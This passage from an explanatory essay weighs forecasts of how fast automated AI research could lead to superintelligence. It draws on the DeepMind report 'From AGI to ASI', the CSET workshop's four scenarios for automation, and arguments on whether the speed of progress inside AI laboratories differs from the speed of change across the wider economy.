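In *From AGI to ASI*, researchers at Google DeepMind are less willing to predict a slowdown. They describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: larger models, new kinds of AI, large groups of cooperating agents, and AI that improves itself. They discuss possible bottlenecks on each, but the routes can run in parallel, so an obstacle to self-improvement wouldn't necessarily stop progress through larger models. They expect growth in any finite system to level off eventually, but they consider it unknown at what point this would happen for automated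 AI research. They conclude that continued acceleration "cannot be ruled out".

This claim is much weaker than a prediction that progress will accelerate, and it is consistent with both Lambert's view and Kokotajlo's. The report's main practical suggestion is to keep measuring how far AI has automated AI research.

### Why more data may not settle the dispute

Measurement may help less than hoped. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on the automation of AI research for researchers, forecasters and policy experts. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants tended to expect either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off below human ability. Newman and Greenblatt both co-wrote the report.

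The participants often talked past each other because they pictured automation differently. Toner and colleagues describe four possibilities:

- **Explosion.** AI does a growing share of research, and faster research soon overcomes whatever is hard to automate.
- **Fizzle.** AI does a growing share of research, but improvements become too hard to find for progress to keep compounding.
- **Amdahl's law.** AI takes over some activities, and the rest hold research to a manageable pace.
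- **Expanding pie.** As AI takes over old activities, progress keeps requiring new ones that only people can do, so people remain central even if progress is very fast.

People can reconcile either picture with evidence that seems to contradict it. At the time of the workshop, AI struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could treat this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame poor software tools that companies would soon fix. When AI takes over more tasks, someone expecting fast progress sees the start of compounding growth, while a sceptic sees AI finishing the easy tasks and getting closer to the hard ones.

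The finding applies to how gains shrink between code and finished work. If AI triples a laboratory's code and raises its progress by a fifth, readers could conclude either that review and judgment will always hold research back or that progress will jump once AI can do those as well, because both conclusions fit the result.

Still, forecasters have changed their minds in response to evidence. In 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier. Redwood Research reports that Greenblatt raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. These changes concern when automation will arrive. There has been much less evidence about what would follow, because nobody has yet observed a fully automated laboratory.

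Some observations could distinguish between the four pictures. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI can't do, which would support the expanding pie. They also propose ranking research tasks by difficulty, from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy, and measuring how quickly AI moves up the ranking. But evidence about the highest level may appear only shortly before full automation, and much of it would be inside companies that have reasons not to publish it.

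### Laboratory speed and economic speed

How fast AI improves inside a laboratory and how fast the economy changes are separate forecasts, but people often use evidence about one to argue about the other. A survey in which most executives see no effect of AI on productivity is weak evidence about whether Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast. Even if they are, hospitals and construction firms won't necessarily change twice as fast.

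Toner and colleagues give two reasons why even a fully automated laboratory might have little immediate effect outside the laboratory. Its AI might need large amounts of data from each new field before it was useful there, and many fields depend on trial and error, in which each experiment takes time and determines what to try next. The delay could be short if the AI could learn a new job from a few examples or practise in simulations. Otherwise, governments might have time to respond after the laboratory was automated and before the wider effects arrived.

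The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that changes in people and organisations will influence the pace of AI's effects more than capability will. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their position is therefore compatible with a fast takeoff in coding and a slow transformation of most other work. The evidence from firms supports them so far, but it covers only light use of AI that was weaker than today's.

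Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, of the research group Epoch AI, separate the two forecasts for another reason. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Erdil and Barnett cite estimates that research and development accounts for only about 20% of labour productivity growth, while most of the rest comes from giving workers more equipment. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect most of AI's value to come from using it throughout the economy, and they think AI might replace much ordinary work before it can replace AI researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to replace AI researchers first, because AI companies have the strongest incentive to automate their own work and already hold the data on how it is done.

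The economy could also change a great deal without any takeoff. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that better chips and software cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Even if the best models stopped improving, work that only a few companies can now afford to give to AI would become cheap. Organisations would still have to find uses for the cheaper AI, and tasks that only people could do would become the bottlenecks.

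The two speeds affect each other, because AI companies buy chips with money from customers and investors. If other firms are slow to adopt AI, AI companies may have less computing power for research. Kwa's model leaves this link out. The AI Futures Project's revenue method relies on a related link, since it uses AI companies' sales to estimate how close AI is to taking over their coding. If sales slowed for reasons unrelated to capability, such as cautious customers or a price war, the method would predict a later date even if AI was getting better at coding just as fast.
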